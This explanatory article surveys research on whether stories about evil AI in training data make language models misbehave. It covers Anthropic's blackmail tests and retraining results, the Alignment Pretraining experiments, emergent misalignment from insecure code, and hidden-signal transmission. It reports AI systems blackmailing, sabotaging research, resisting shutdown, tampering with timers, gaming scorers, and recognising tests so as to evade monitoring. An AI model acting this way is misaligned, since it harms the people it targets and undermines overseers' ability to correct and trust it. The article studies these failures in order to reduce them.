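Stories about dangerous machines may affect how AI systems behave, because language models learn from text that includes HAL, Skynet and decades of argument about AI turning on people. Some researchers suspect that a model trained on enough of this text will behave like the AIs it describes when someone gives it the role of an AI under threat. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, because warnings about misalignment would help cause it.

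### How a story could become behaviour

A model that has only been pre-trained continues whatever text it receives. Suppose the text describes a computer that handles a company's email and discovers that an executive plans to shut it down. The computer fights back in many stories that begin this way, so the model may continue this one similarly. If the model controls a real email account, it could continue the story by sending someone a threat.

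Post-training is supposed to prevent this by teaching the model to write as one character, a helpful assistant. But the model may stop writing as that character in situations that post-training did not cover.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive more often when it said the situation was real, but it could still have been role-playing. Characters in thrillers believe their situations are real, so a model playing a villain could also say that its situation was real.

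A model can also learn what kind of thing it is supposed to be without copying a particular scene. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model that researchers trained on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it replied in German. Similarly, a model that learned that AI systems deceive their makers, and that it was an AI system, might deceive its own makers.

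During training, the commercial model Claude 4 also sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own safety research, probably because its training data included published transcripts of those experiments. Anthropic had to take extra steps to get rid of the behaviour.

Alexander Turner, who led the work on the theorem about power and shutdown, studies this problem at Google DeepMind. He told Transformer that it was still "pretty hypothetical", although he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He finds it suspicious that models misbehave so much like the AI systems in earlier blog posts and papers. But the writers may simply have predicted it correctly, or researchers may find only the behaviour they look for.

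### Anthropic's attempt to remove the blackmail

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* described how the company had tried to stop its models from blackmailing people in the test with the executive. A technical version with the same title, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), gives more detail.

The researchers first gave Claude Sonnet 4 about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a temptation much like those in the tests. This made surprisingly little difference. When they then used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, misbehaviour almost disappeared.

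In another set of examples, a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. These examples worked just as well with far less text, although they looked nothing like the tests. Finally, the researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, the written principles Anthropic wants it to follow, along with stories about admirable AI systems.

| Extra training | What the test measured | Before | After |
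|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in situations close to the tests | Average of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime | 22% | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | The same average | 22% | 3% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | The same average | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about the constitution, with stories of admirable AIs | Blackmail only | 65% | 19% |

The last row comes from a different experiment, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

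Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. For Haiku 4.5 this is weak evidence, because Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic trained it and Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 also hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The zero scores of later models are therefore more impressive, but they cover only one kind of misconduct, and later Claude models broke into real organisations' systems.

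### Whether bad stories caused the blackmail

Good stories can improve a model's behaviour even if bad stories did not cause the problem, so an improvement does not show that bad stories were the cause.

Kutasov and colleagues have some evidence about the cause. They compared versions of a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, changing only the name of the AI in it. The model misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude, but much more often when it had a randomly chosen name. This suggests that the model had learned good conduct as part of being Claude, and that under another name it relied on a more general idea of how an AI behaves.

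The researchers think the model "most likely" got its general idea of AI from science fiction. They did not test this by retraining the model without science fiction. The idea could equally have come from news reports, safety research or stories about human schemers.

The researchers also argue that post-training did not create the behaviour. At the time of Claude 4, Anthropic's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so it hardly covered agents that use tools. When the researchers ran a smaller version of post-training, misbehaviour fell slightly. However, that version concentrated on teaching good behaviour, so the result provides little evidence about whether training a model to succeed at programming or other difficult tasks made the blackmail more likely.

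News coverage left out much of this uncertainty. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic attributed the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Euronews (2026) narrowed this to fictional stories on the internet, and The Next Web made a similar claim in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). Silicon Canals correctly objected that the experiments had not isolated science fiction as the cause or ruled out other explanations.

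Futurism accused Anthropic of blaming the internet for its own product's behavior. The complaint is fair to the company's one-sentence explanation but less fair to its technical one, in which Anthropic attributes much of the behavior to gaps in its safety training.

### Training models on different accounts of AI

A better test is to train otherwise similar models from scratch on different text about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with four fairly small models in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with almost everything about AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

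The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one situation, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The artificial documents covered many of the same situations, so the researchers held back some questions to test whether the effect carried over to new ones. Finally, they gave all four models the same post-training. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

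| Text about AI in pre-training | Familiar situations | New situations | Familiar situations after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Almost none | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last column gives the results when the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

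The documents about good behaviour had a large effect that carried over to new situations and survived post-training. The documents about bad behaviour had a much smaller effect, raising the misalignment rate by six percentage points in familiar situations and not at all in new ones. After post-training, the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when a model has learned it clearly.

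Timing also mattered. When the researchers added the documents about misbehaving AI only at the end of pre-training, the model chose the misaligned action 74 per cent of the time, and still did so 43 per cent of the time after post-training. So such text can do lasting harm, at least when it is concentrated late in training.

The experiment is good evidence that training text about AI affects models' answers, but it didn't test the effect of science fiction separately. The documents about bad behaviour included research papers, news articles and lectures as well as fiction. The filter removed ordinary technical articles about machine learning as well as stories that mentioned HAL 9000. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than working as an agent. Random guessing would select the misaligned option half the time, so the 45 per cent for ordinary text does not indicate a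 strong tendency to misbehave.

Tice and colleagues separately tested old novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. These stories improved behaviour far less than documents about specific dilemmas, possibly because most of a novel is about other things. Anthropic had more success with stories, but it used more capable models and wrote the stories to fit its constitution. Kutasov and colleagues do not know which features of their stories mattered. Many of the stories showed an AI handling difficult conversations calmly, but the researchers say any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked.

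### Bad code and broader misconduct

In 2025, Jan Betley and his colleagues found that a model can start behaving maliciously without reading any new stories. They trained well-behaved models further on programs with security flaws. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model then recommended enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

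*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the programs were secure, or when they were insecure but presented as teaching material. This suggests that the insecure code mattered because of what it implied about the character writing it. A teacher may write insecure code to demonstrate a flaw, but someone who passes it off as sound work is careless or malicious.

Vetter and colleagues reproduced the effect in four openly available models. They trained the models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked them general questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5 per cent after training on good advice.

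They also examined the models' internal activity. The harmful training had strengthened patterns associated with sarcasm, manipulation and requests for an "evil" assistant. When the researchers artificially strengthened one such pattern in a well-behaved model, 62 per cent of its answers became misaligned. Weakening a pattern in a misbehaving model could cut misaligned answers to about 1 per cent. So these patterns help cause the behaviour.

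To find out where the patterns might have come from, the team searched a million web documents for text that activated them. They found many stories about villains and domination, which fits the self-fulfilling hypothesis. But models trained on those human-written documents did not reliably become misaligned, while models trained on questions and answers that another AI had written from the same material did.

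One explanation is that a model can learn from stories what a villain is like, but needs examples of an assistant answering like a villain before it behaves like one. The experiment does not show that the stories are harmless, because the models were probably pre-trained on many similar ones, and without those they might have had no villain to imitate.

Removing text about AI would not be enough to prevent this. Tice and colleagues trained their four models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, and all four became broadly misaligned, including the one whose earlier training data contained almost nothing about AI. After training on the medical advice, one of that model's answers was that men should hold most decision-making power. Its earlier training data still included human tyrants and criminals, whose behavior it could imitate.

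Misalignment can also spread through text with no story in it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes training a model on lists of numbers produced by a misaligned model. The new model could become misaligned too, even when the researchers first removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

### Stories or rewards

The main rival explanation for misconduct is training that rewards success however the model achieves it. Such training can teach a model to cheat without any example from fiction.

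Training rewards explain most of the cheating in earlier sections better than stories do. OpenAI's o3 tampered with a timer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to satisfy a scorer. Neither much resembles a film plot, but both make sense for systems trained to get high scores. Rewards also explain the sabotaged shutdowns better, because clearer instructions ended the resistance, and a model playing HAL would have no reason to obey an order just because it was clearer.

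Human writing is the better explanation for the blackmail. Developers are unlikely to have rewarded a model for threatening to expose an affair, but such threats are common in fiction. The model could have learned them from stories that aren't about AI, since most fictional blackmailers are human. MJ Rathbun's attack on the programmer who rejected its work could also have come from writing that isn't about AI, since the internet is full of angry posts by people whose work was rejected.

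Both sources can also contribute to the same behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which models became broadly misaligned under realistic conditions. Ordinary safety training made them behave well in conversation but not as agents. When the researchers used documents to break the association between reward hacking and bad character, the wider misconduct disappeared. Plausibly, the models had learned from human writing that people who cheat are bad in other ways too, so when rewards taught them to cheat, they began to misbehave in other ways as well.

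If this is right, the result of Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed training tasks might also have depended partly on what the model had read. The rewards still started the change in its behavior, since its pre-training was the same before and after.

### What developers and writers could do

One proposal is to filter stories and articles about dangerous AI out of the training data. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, filtering helped, but much less than adding good examples, and most of its advantage disappeared after post-training. It also discarded about 9 per cent of the text, much of it harmless. A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article made the more basic objection that a capable enough system could work out the argument from instrumental goals for itself.

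A narrower filter makes more sense. Alek Westover of Redwood Research suggests removing descriptions of developers' security measures for catching misbehaving models. A model trying to evade those measures would then have to work out how they operate, and might make mistakes that exposed it. Knowledge of safety tests seems to be a particular problem. Redwood reports that in some evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4 suspected a test less than 10 per cent of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested more than 80 per cent of the time, probably because its training included similar tests.

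Developers could also keep the stories but label them as examples of bad behaviour. According to Transformer, a filter works only if it catches roughly 90 per cent of the harmful text, but a model that learns from labels may recognise similar stories that nobody has labelled. The Claude and *Alignment Pretraining* experiments did not test this method, so there is less reason to rely on it.

The evidence is strongest for adding better examples. The models that Tice and colleagues trained on good documents scored only 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability. Most of the benefit came from documents added near the end of pre-training, so developers could improve an existing model without starting again. But the good documents did not protect models from emergent misalignment, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning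 to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating.

Some people suggest that writers should stop publishing accounts of AI disaster. AI Futures Project replies in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that anything it writes is "a drop in the ocean" beside the thousands of existing stories. It accepts that models can learn bad behaviour from such text, but argues that this usually happens only when the text is very prominent in the training data and post-training does little to correct the behaviour. AI Futures Project publishes scenarios of this kind, including *AI 2027*, so it has an interest in the answer. Tice and colleagues based their question about an AI designing its successor on a passage from that scenario.

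Their results mostly support its position. Documents about misbehaving AI did lasting damage when the researchers concentrated them at the end of pre-training, a stage that developers control. Avoiding the subject would also make good examples harder to write. Many of the documents that improved the models' behaviour described an AI that considered doing something harmful and decided against it, and such stories have to describe the harm.
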